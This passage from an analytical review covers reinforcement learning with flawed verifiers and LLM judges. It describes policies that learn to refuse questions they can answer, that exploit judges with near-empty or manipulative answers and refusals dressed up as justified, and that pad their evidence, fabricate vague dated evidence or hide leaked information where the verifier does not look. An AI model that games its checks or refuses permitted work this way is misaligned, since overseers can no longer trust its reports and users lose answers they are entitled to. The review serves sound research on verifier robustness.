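Strictness alone explains part of the loss. Yue and Vance added random rejections to the answer key until the policies trained with it abstained as often as those trained with the judges. Llama then refused 50 per cent of the former capitals and Qwen refused 19 per cent. When trained with the judges, Qwen refused 53 to 82 per cent.

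The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers. Yue and Vance copied the Mistral judge's rejections onto the training questions, then decided by hand how many of the twelve answers to reject. The table shows the percentage of known former capitals that each model refused afterwards.

| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
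|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which could differ widely. With none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9 per cent and the other 54 per cent. But for both models, every run with all twelve rejected had a higher refusal rate than every run with none rejected.

A second version of the experiment is more convincing because the verifier was lenient. The verifier copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched setting, and after training Llama abstained on only 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary new questions. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about former capitals when the verifier had accepted all twelve training answers, and 90 per cent when the verifier had rejected them all. A general reluctance to answer cannot explain that difference.

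The policies also distinguished more sharply between former and present-day states than the judges did. The OLMo judge, at its strictest, rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The policy trained on its verdicts refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day states. A likely reason is that the policy can detect from a new question whether it concerns a former state, but has no access to the score the judge would have given its answer.

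### The model could still name the capitals

Yue and Vance tested whether training had erased the answers that the models refused to give. They blocked the tokens that begin "I don't know" and similar phrases, which forced the trained models to answer. Llama then named the correct capital for 95 per cent of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90 per cent. Most of these answers were the same as before training.

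When forced to answer every new question, models trained with the Qwen judge at its strictest were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the untrained models. Accuracy fell further in some other runs, which ended with the model saying "I don't know" to everything. Four of these runs had used the answer key on NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. When forced to answer, these models were right on 4 per cent of questions, compared with 26 per cent before training.

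The answer key caused that collapse because it, too, rejected correct answers. Its reference answers were short strings, and it rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that a separate audit counted as correct. These rejections affected all kinds of question, so the models learned to abstain in general. The rule-based verifier in *TruthRL* probably had the same effect.

### What did not carry over to new questions

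A judge's mistakes about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges would have, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. The policy had memorised particular wrong answers without learning a general habit.

Yue and Vance confirmed this with a verifier whose mistakes had no pattern that a model could recognise. It rewarded a fixed 35 per cent of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, a calculation that gives an arbitrary but repeatable number for each question and answer. By the end of training, the verifier rewarded 83 to 85 per cent of the policies' remaining wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it rewarded 35 to 36 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

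Several of the experiments fit on one scale, which divides the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| What the verifier did | Effect carried over (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1 |
| Rejected correct answers on a random half of every question type | 4 |
| Rewarded the wrong answers that one judge favoured | 9 |
| Rejected the correct answers that a strict judge rejected | 17–27 |
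| Rewarded long answers | 67 |
| Rejected most correct answers on eight question types | 77–87 |

The effect carried over when the policy could recognise the pattern from the question or from its own answer, for example from the answer's form. When a verifier rewarded wrong answers for being long, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The OLMo judge also changed the form of Llama's answers, but in a helpful way. Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of its new answers to questions it had previously got wrong were correct. In a run with no penalty for drifting from the original model, a small Granite model from IBM answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

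The trained policies also learned little from the verifier's information about individual answers. Yue and Vance compared them with a simple rule that samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, gives the most common one, and abstains on the questions where the samples agree least. The rule abstained as often as the policy did. On a reward scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answers scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences could be due to chance.

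The knowledge of these three verifiers corrected about one additional answer in a hundred, counted question by question. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the verifier is not available when the policy answers a new question. Training mainly taught the models to produce in one attempt the answers they could already reach by sampling 32 and checking whether they agreed.

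### Why the usual measures and a vote of judges missed it

A developer who monitored accuracy and abstention would probably not have noticed the lost capitals, because the judges changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the total. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

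After training with the Qwen judge at the key-matched setting, Llama refused to answer for 42 per cent of the former capitals it had known. Individual runs ranged from 10 to 68 per cent, so the size of this loss is uncertain. The usual measures nevertheless suggested an improvement. Wrong answers fell from 18 per cent at the default threshold to 6 per cent, the reward recalculated with the correct answers stayed within a point of the earlier score, and Llama abstained on only 26 per cent of new questions.

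Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they rejected many of the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. Yue and Vance formed a jury of five judges from different developers, which accepted an answer if at least three judges did. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at the strictest setting it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, and the policies refused to give 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the former capitals they had known.

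A looser jury might have done less harm. Set to reward as many wrong answers as single judges did at an intermediate threshold, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve. Yue and Vance did not train a model with this looser jury.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Yue and Vance also trained the models without a judge or an answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they counted that answer as correct when assigning rewards. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

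Across the two models and three question sets, the resulting policies scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, which is well within the margin of error. They refused 9 per cent (Qwen) and 11 per cent (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. When all 32 samples had to agree, these rates rose to 24 and 59 per cent. The method used no judge, so it avoided the judges' blind spot, but it could still pass on the model's own blind spot.

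The method also depends on how well agreement among the model's samples predicts whether an answer is right. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, answers were right at least half the time only if 29 or more samples agreed. A cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Finding a suitable cut-off takes some questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels. Policies trained with better-informed verifiers still scored higher than those trained on their own agreement, by 2.0 points on average with Sonnet and 3.1 with the judge that saw the references.

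### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one recent preprint, which mainly used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers a few words long. Most settings had two to six runs. Three smaller models showed the same but weaker effects. Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories there, so the researchers had no pattern to test and trained no models on those requests.

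The loss of former capitals also depended on strict thresholds, and with thresholds of 0.5 the judges caused almost none. Yue and Vance found a second loss in questions asking which country a place is in. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to give 83 per cent of the answers of this kind that it had been sure of and got right, compared with 42 per cent after equally strict random rejections. At the key-matched setting, the difference between judges and random rejections disappeared. Former capitals are the only category where the study shows a loss at a threshold a developer might reasonably choose.

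In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that patterned false rejects can be fairly harmless. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and made the verifier reject correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect verifier. Patterned false accepts did more harm, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome.

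The two results are compatible. A model doing arithmetic could give the same correct answer in another format, but when the judge rejected the correct answer for the capital of Yugoslavia, the model's best available response was to abstain. False rejects that follow a pattern should therefore do more harm when the policy has no other way to do the task that the judge will accept.

### What this could mean for a leakage verifier

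Nobody has tested whether a leakage verifier can cause this kind of loss, so the following is an inference. A forecaster has more freedom than a model answering a trivia question, because it chooses its own evidence. If the verifier regularly and wrongly flagged one kind of claim as leakage, the forecaster could stop making that kind of claim and cite something else. It would still answer every question, but without evidence it was allowed to use.

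Quarterly company results are a plausible example. In a stock forecast that Zhang and Stadie print, quarterly revenue figures make up five of the ten claims by the model trained with TEMPO, and the verifier accepted their dates. But one of the four periods in the stock training data, which supplies 300 of the 1,200 questions, begins in March 2023, shortly after many companies had published their fourth-quarter results. The verifier is instructed to date such results one to two months after the quarter ends, so by the end of February. If the verifier dated them even a few days too late, the program would count them as leaks, whichever companies the question concerned.

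TEMPO's reward would then discourage all claims of that kind. When only one output in a group cites a flagged figure, its advantage is about −3.2. Once no output cites quarterly results, the group can reach performance mode. But GRPO compares only the outputs within a group, so the comparison would not show that a forecast citing quarterly results might have been more accurate. The penalty for listing fewer than eight items would not prevent this, because the policy could fill the list with other claims.

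The effect might be small if the false alarms were confined to one period. In Yue and Vance's experiments, rejecting 80 per cent of the correct answers to one type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50 per cent raised them by only 10. The policy might also learn a narrower behaviour, such as avoiding quarterly results published just before the cutoff.

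Background facts without exact dates are less likely to be wrongly rejected under TEMPO, because a claim with no date passes automatically. They would be more likely to be rejected by a verifier that followed Zhang and colleagues' evaluation rule, which treats a vague date as the end of the period it covers. Their checker also decides some verdicts by category alone, so if it consistently misclassified one kind of permissible fact as an outcome, it would reject that kind every time.

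TEMPO's control results could not reveal such a pattern, because Zhang and Stadie report only an overall rate for each model and task. The highest rate, 0.7 per cent of claims, could come from scattered mistakes, or from the verifier wrongly flagging a third of the claims of a kind that made up 2 per cent of the evidence.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own samples would not safely replace a leakage verifier. A model that remembers how a court case ended is likely to give that outcome in most of its samples, so the reward would favour the memorised answer. To test directly what a model learns from a verifier's patterned mistakes, a developer could flag one permissible kind of claim as leakage by hand during training, leave every other verdict unchanged, and count how often the trained model uses that kind of claim in new forecasts.

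## How do models learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task?

A model can learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task once it happens to produce an output that the verifier wrongly accepts. The reward makes similar outputs more probable, so wrong acceptances become more frequent even if the verifier doesn't change. A verifier error rate measured on the model's outputs before training can therefore be far too low by the end of training.

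### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of one kind of bad output and 2 per cent of all others. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 of the untrained policy's bad outputs, the verifier's false-accept rate is 2.1 per cent. If training raises that share to half, the rate rises to 46 per cent, even though the verifier still judges each output exactly as before. The earlier calculations for random mistakes do not cover this change because they assumed fixed error rates.

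A simplified model of training shows what the growth depends on:

change in p per step ≈ c × p × (f − m)

Here *p* is the share of the policy's outputs that are of the wrongly accepted kind, *f* is the probability that the verifier accepts such an output, *m* is the average acceptance rate for all the policy's outputs, and *c* is the strength of one training step. The share grows only if the verifier accepts this kind of output more often than it accepts the policy's outputs on average (*f* > *m*). Because the change is proportional to *p*, growth is slow at first and then accelerates, and an output that the policy never produces cannot become more common.

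Hard tasks are therefore riskier than easy ones. When the policy solves almost no problems, *m* is close to zero and nearly any trick is an improvement, but a trick gains little when the policy already solves most problems and *m* is high. GRPO strengthens this effect because it gives a rare success more weight than a common one.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which one of their own training runs collapsed. The policy had to solve reasoning problems, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy drifted sharply away from the original model, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and was writing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge consistently passed.

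Gao and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, before LLM judges became common in training, and called it over-optimisation. They used one reward model as a stand-in for true preferences and trained the policy on rewards from another. As training continued, the policy's score from the model it was trained on kept rising, while its score from the stand-in began to fall. The coding policy described earlier, trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, followed a similar pattern.

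### Which mistakes a policy finds

A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, using seven judges, and tracked 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution. A rule-based check, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct.

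Their prediction rests on a quantity they call exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded outputs of one kind to expect in a training step:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs of that kind × probability that the judge accepts them

For example, with 256 outputs per step, a kind of answer that makes up 2 per cent of outputs and passes 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that makes up 1 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The first should spread sooner, although the judge passes the second more often.

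Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds of exploit, so even a judge that accepted them all would have wrongly rewarded fewer than 0.03 responses per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy beforehand on data in which each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. In three comparison runs without this fine-tuning, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps.

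With the preparation, exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. In all 12 runs where it took hold, the kind of answer that spread first had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. Six further runs included only two kinds of answer, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data. In each of these runs, the kind with the higher exposure again spread first.

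A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. In one pair of related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (97.9 per cent) in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one (93.3 per cent) in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted more of the empty answers, which rarely appear in an ordinary accuracy test.

The experiment is better evidence about which weakness a policy finds first than about how often policies find one unaided. Exploitation became established only after a kind of answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At 0.03 rewards per step, the unprepared policy would need about 8,000 steps to earn 234 rewards, unless the rate rose. But Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed without anyone planting the behaviour, so natural rates can evidently be high enough.

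### How far retraining the judge helps

After their run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten nearly empty responses to questions from five benchmarks. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, on average and in the worst combination of response and benchmark. The last column gives each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect.

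| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Worst case (%) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 empty examples | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

The 72B judge agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the nearly empty responses. A developer who checked it only on ordinary answers would have had no reason to expect the collapse.

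The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' remedy. They took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, which usually lack substance, labelled them all as failures and added them to the training data of an existing judge. Acceptance fell almost to zero, and agreement with people hardly changed. But most of the improvement over the plain 7B model, from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent, came from the existing training data. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

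Changing how the judge is used reduced false accepts less reliably. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72B judge's average false-accept rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72B judge's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions. This method needs a reference answer, so a leakage verifier without one could not use it.

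A low rate on ten known responses also does not show how well the judge would do against a policy that keeps searching for new ones. Zhao and colleagues simply searched for phrases similar in meaning to those they already had, and found more that fooled GPT-4o. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of empty answer in four of their runs, as a developer might after discovering a weakness, and in all four the policy exploited a different kind.

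The weakness that a policy exploits can change even without such a rule. Once one kind of answer makes up most of the outputs, *m* in the formula above rises towards that kind's acceptance rate. Only a kind that the judge accepts more often can then become more common. In three of the six runs with two kinds of answer, a kind with a higher acceptance rate had replaced the first by step 300.

### A policy that fooled a stronger judge

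A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no single correct answer. Their standard of quality was the 0 to 9 score given by gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. They then trained policies with the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

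On a fixed set of answers, the trained judges agreed with the large model to a similar degree whether or not they reasoned. But policies trained with judges that did not reason kept scoring higher with their own judge and eventually scored lower with the large model. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very high with the large model as well as with their own judge.

When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse requests and add text that made the refusal look justified. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, fooled a 120-billion-parameter one. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. In that benchmark's creative writing section, the policy beat the baseline answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time and ranked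 above several leading models.

Liu and colleagues saw answers that tried to manipulate the score in preliminary runs, so they added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judges' prompt before the main experiments. Despite these changes, the policies still learned to get high scores by manipulating the judges.

A likely explanation is that a small judge trained to reason like the large model also acquires its weaknesses. The policy can then find those weaknesses through the small judge and exploit them in the large one. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning judges worked well only if they had learned from the large model's reasoning. Those that learned only from its scores did not have the same effect, and neither did non-reasoning judges given scoring criteria written by the large model.

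Their main runs used no penalty for drifting from the original model, because adding one had not improved results in their tests. A strong penalty might have kept the trained models closer to ordinary answers, but it would also have limited genuine improvement.

### When an exact check scores every output

In most of these studies, the measure of true quality is imperfect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every output. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

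The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that are necessary, with recall, the share of necessary features that are cited. If three features are necessary and the explanation cites only those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the combined score to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy with the exact score and with several degraded versions of it. One flawed check, which they call the sufficiency proxy, tests only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision. Both explanations in the example get full marks on it, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Another flawed check measures only recall, and a third tests only whether the explanation names the right decision. The table gives the true scores on 96 cases governed by rules the policy had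 not seen in training. The score before training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training, held-out cases |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667 |

On the same held-out cases, the policy trained against the sufficiency proxy scored 0.940 on that proxy. It had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, citing an average of 7.5 and 8.6 of the ten in two runs. The explanations were not noticeably longer, so a length limit would not have caught the problem. Training against the recall-only check led to the same behaviour, with the average number of cited features rising from 6.1 to 7.4.

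The decision-only check failed for a different reason. During training, nearly every output named the right decision, so all outputs in a group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

An LLM judge did far better than these flawed formal checks, so a formal rule is not automatically safer than an LLM. During training, the true score of the policy trained on the judge stayed level with that of the policy trained on the exact score, and Arunkumar and colleagues class the judge as harmless. Despite its errors, the judge still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, whereas the sufficiency proxy often preferred the worse one.

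However, the judge had an unusually narrow task. It replaced only the program that identifies which features an explanation cites. The rest of the reward still came from the exact calculation, so the judge never had to determine which features mattered. TEMPO also leaves the final calculation to a program, but its LLM has to supply the date on which information became public, and that date decides the result.

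The direction of the padding result held in ten further runs with different models and settings. Training with the sufficiency proxy always gave a lower true score than training with the exact score, and in seven runs the drop exceeded two standard errors. The size of the drop varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. All the policies were small, and the task was always to explain decisions made by rules.

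*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also gets better verdicts by giving an LLM less to decide. In this benchmark, AI agents carry out tasks such as updating contacts or scheduling meetings on a simulated smartphone. A program checks whether the agent took the required actions, in a valid order and on time. An LLM judges only the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message. The verifier also includes checks against attempts to exploit it.

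On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99 per cent of those the combined verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53 per cent when an LLM judged everything. These and the other published figures imply that the LLM alone accepted about a third of the failed runs, while the combined verifier accepted fewer than 1 per cent. Training could raise either rate, since both were measured on a fixed set of runs. But a policy has fewer verifier mistakes to find when most of the verdict comes from exact comparisons.

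### TEMPO's collapse into short templates

TEMPO's reward went through four versions, and in the first three the policies learned to reduce flagged claims or avoid the check without making better forecasts. In the first version, the share of listed evidence that the reasoning cited fell from 88 to 53 per cent within 50 steps. Zhang and Stadie report that the model had learned to make up vague, safe-sounding evidence with dates before the cutoff. By step 200, more than 90 per cent of outputs were malformed, up from 2 per cent at the start. The program cannot extract an evidence list from a malformed output, so it cannot flag any claims there, and the penalty for breaking the format was too weak to prevent this.

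The second version added the gate between leakage and accuracy and rewarded the model for citing its evidence. This stopped the fall in citations, but training on another model, gpt-oss-20b, began to break down at step 35 and halted at step 63. Zhang and Stadie blame the breakdown on badly scaled rewards and penalties, including a format penalty that had grown large enough to outweigh all the others.

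The third version capped that penalty, and training no longer broke down, but Qwen3.5 settled into a short template. Its evidence lists shrank from 7–9 items to 3–5, and its reasoning from more than 150 words to 60–80. The reward did not discourage this because it depended on flagged claims, accuracy and the share of evidence cited, but not on the amount of evidence or reasoning. A short list is also safer, since each additional claim could be flagged.

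The final version kept the factor for citing evidence and added the other two described earlier, for the length of the evidence list and of the reasoning. Both are simple ratios:

evidence factor = number of items ÷ 8, up to a maximum of 1

reasoning factor = number of words ÷ 120, up to a maximum of 1

An output with four evidence items and 70 words of reasoning now keeps only 0.5 × 0.58, or 29 per cent, of its accuracy reward, even if it cites every item it lists. Zhang and Stadie also penalised drift from the original model in an output's content, but not in its fixed formatting. In all six final training runs, the number of evidence items and the length of the reasoning stayed within one standard deviation of the original model's. Because the changes were made together, the contribution of each is unknown.

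The format penalty can still be smaller than the penalty for a flagged claim. Zhang and Stadie intend a malformed output always to have a lower advantage than the worst valid one, but they also cap the penalty at five times the group's highest advantage. In a group with ten clean outputs, one with a flagged claim and one that is malformed, leaving out the smaller terms, each clean output has an advantage of +0.30 and the flagged one has −3.0. The cap therefore limits the malformed output to −1.5, half the penalty for the flagged claim. A malformed output still never gains probability from its reward, which may be why the final runs did not repeat the earlier failure.

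The three factors measure how much evidence and reasoning there is and whether the reasoning cites the evidence, but not whether the evidence is true or relevant. This allows padding of the kind that Arunkumar and colleagues found. In the printed forecast of Patty Mills's contract, the model trained with TEMPO listed ten items of evidence and cited them all. One gave his scoring average as 8.3 points per game, although Zhang and Stadie's description of the case gives 10.8. Another credited him with a 2016 championship that his team did not win. Neither error reduced the reward. The untrained model also got his average wrong, at 8.5, so training may not have caused such mistakes, but it does not correct them.

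### The parts of an output that TEMPO does not examine

As explained earlier, the LLM verifier sees only dated claims from the evidence list. A program checks a few features of the rest:

| Part of the output | What TEMPO checks | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form thinking | Nothing | Any later knowledge it contains |
| Dated evidence | Whether the date is too early, and the number of items | Whether the claim is true or relevant |
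| Undated evidence | The number of items | When the information became public |
| Reasoning | Its length and citations | Any new facts it introduces |
| Prediction | Its accuracy, if the whole group is clean | Whether it follows from the evidence |

The policy can reduce its count of flagged claims by using earlier evidence, as Zhang and Stadie intend. It can get the same leakage reward by keeping the later information in places the verifier does not check or in forms it does not detect.

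Suppose six of the 12 outputs in a group have one flagged claim each, three are clean, and three contain a leak that the verifier misses. The six flagged outputs each get an advantage of −0.96, and the other six each get +0.96. Training therefore reinforces the missed leaks as much as the clean outputs. If only one of the six unflagged outputs were clean and the other five contained missed leaks, most of the gain in probability would go to outputs that leak.

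Zhang and Stadie offer a proof, which they call "reward hacking resistance", that a policy cannot gain by accepting some leakage in return for accuracy, because leakage keeps its groups out of performance mode. The proof covers only leaks that the verifier flags, and it requires large groups. As the earlier calculation showed, an output with a missed leak can receive a higher reward than a clean one if the leak improves the forecast.

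It is not known whether TEMPO's final policies learned to exploit this. The training runs were short, which gave the policies less chance to learn rare tricks. At 96 outputs per step, the stock and salary runs produced about 20,000 outputs each. Outputs as rare as the empty answers from Lyu and colleagues' untrained policy would have appeared about twice in each run, too seldom to spread.

Dating a fact too early is a much more ordinary mistake. Zhang and Stadie added examples to the prompt to make it less common, and the verifier is mainly there to correct it. If 5 per cent of outputs contained this mistake and the verifier missed half of them, training would reward two or three undetected leaks at every step from the start.

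## Can the verifier that trained a model show that the leakage is gone?

The verifier that trained a model can show that the model now writes fewer claims that the verifier flags. It cannot show on its own that the leakage is gone, because it will probably miss the same kinds of leak in testing that it missed in training. Even a verifier that dated every claim correctly could not rule out leakage, since a model can use a memorized outcome while citing only permissible evidence.

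### One verifier for the reward, the checkpoint and the test

Zhang and Stadie score their tests with the same process that set the training rewards, including the same Gemini model for checking dates, so that training and test figures are directly comparable. The test questions are new to the policy, so a low leakage rate does show that its trained behaviour carries over to them. The verifier can also still flag the trained policies' claims, and did so in about one stock forecast in six.

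The same verifier also helped to choose which version of each policy to report. Zhang and Stadie tested the policy on held-out questions at 15 points during training and saved the version with the lowest measured leakage rate. They then evaluated this version and the final one, and reported whichever had the better combination of low leakage and well-formed outputs. This rule can select the version that leaks more. Suppose that 4 per cent of one version's claims leak and the verifier misses half of those leaks, while 5 per cent of another version's claims leak and the verifier misses 70 per cent of those. The measured rates are 2.0 and 1.5 per cent, so the rule selects the second version.

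Suppose the verifier missed half of all leaks before training, and its false-alarm rate stayed at the level measured on the control set. To explain the whole fall in flagged claims in TEMPO's results without any real improvement, it would have to miss between 79 and 94 per cent of leaks after training, depending on the task and model. That would be an extreme change, so some of the reduction is probably real, though a smaller rise in the miss rate would still make it look larger than it is.

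### Competing methods with the same judge

In TEMPO's experiments, Gemini 3 Flash Preview sets the training rewards and also checks the dates that determine every method's final leakage rate. It writes the search queries for the retrieval method and TimeSPEC, and it extracts and checks TimeSPEC's claims. TEMPO has therefore been trained to avoid claims that Gemini flags, and TimeSPEC has already removed them before the final test. The prompt-only and retrieval methods do neither, so the test favours TEMPO and TimeSPEC over them by an unknown amount.

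TEMPO has an advantage that TimeSPEC lacks, because it trained on the exact check that the test uses. TimeSPEC's filter has different instructions and can consult search results. TimeSPEC's last step also receives the surviving facts without their dates, and Qwen has to date them again. If Qwen gives a permissible fact a date that is too late, the final check counts it as a leak, because the verifier corrects only dates that are too early. The shared test may therefore put TimeSPEC at a disadvantage, but TimeSPEC still had the lower leakage rate in five of the six cases.

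There is still a good case for a shared metric. If every method had its own judge, a difference in leakage rates might only reflect how strict the judges were. Even a poor shared verifier ranks the methods correctly, apart from sampling error, if its error rates are the same for all of them and it flags leaks more often than clean claims. The control sets suggest that false alarms are rare.

But the control sets cannot show whether the miss rate is the same for every method. Suppose 5 per cent of claims leak under each of two methods, and the verifier misses 20 per cent of one method's leaks and 60 per cent of the other's. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates are 4 and 2 per cent. The whole difference is measurement bias even though the evaluation is identical, contrary to Zhang and Stadie's argument that an identical evaluation leaves no room for such bias. Training one method on the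 verifier's verdicts could well make the miss rates differ in this way.

### When the judge and the model are related

A judge can also favour a model that it has never rewarded. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in judges related to the source of a model's training data. "Leakage" here means that a judge's preferences pass into another model through that model's training data, not that the model uses forbidden information.

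They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The same three LLMs then judged the students against one another on two public benchmarks. If GPT-4o and Gemini were impartial and equally capable, they should roughly agree on how often GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's. The bias score for each student is

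bias = (win rate from its own judge − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

where the average is over the two judges, and the reported figure is the mean for the two students. A bias of 23.6 per cent would result, for example, if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 61.8 per cent and the other judge gave that student 38.2 per cent.

Li, Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers. The two can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can have learned from the other, which the researchers call inheritance. To test inheritance, they had a model that had learned from the judge write the training answers for a new student.

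| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Bias (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts as before | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8 |

These figures are for one student model, Mistral 7B, and the pairing of GPT and Gemini models. For the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama, the bias was almost zero with both students tested. The score only detects disagreement between the judges, so this could mean that both were impartial or that they had the same preferences.

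One variant is closer to TEMPO's situation. Each LLM chose the better of two existing answers, and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The bias was then 5.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the bias when the student imitated the judge's own writing. However, the student learned from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning writes new outputs and has them scored at every step. The student therefore had less opportunity to learn what the judge overrates.

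When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, they did no better than guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 per cent of the time. A developer therefore could not detect the bias by asking a judge whether it recognises the writer. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the bias between the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, so much of it seems to come from style.

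Later studies of a simpler question, whether judges favour their own model or family, disagree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own answers, even when they were among the weakest. The size of the effect depended on the judge and the measure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M judges showed no significant favouritism towards their own families, with estimated effects between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. That analysis subtracts human ratings of the same answers to remove real differences in quality. It then subtracts the average effect among unrelated judges, which would also hide a bias that all the judges share.

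TEMPO's verifier comes from Google and its policies from Alibaba, so they are neither the same model nor from the same family. Outsiders cannot rule out inheritance, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. But judging a date is less subjective than choosing between two essays, and Li, Sun and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers. For TEMPO, the training itself is a bigger concern than any prior relationship between the models, because the policy learned directly from the verifier's verdicts.

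### A model that screens its own hints

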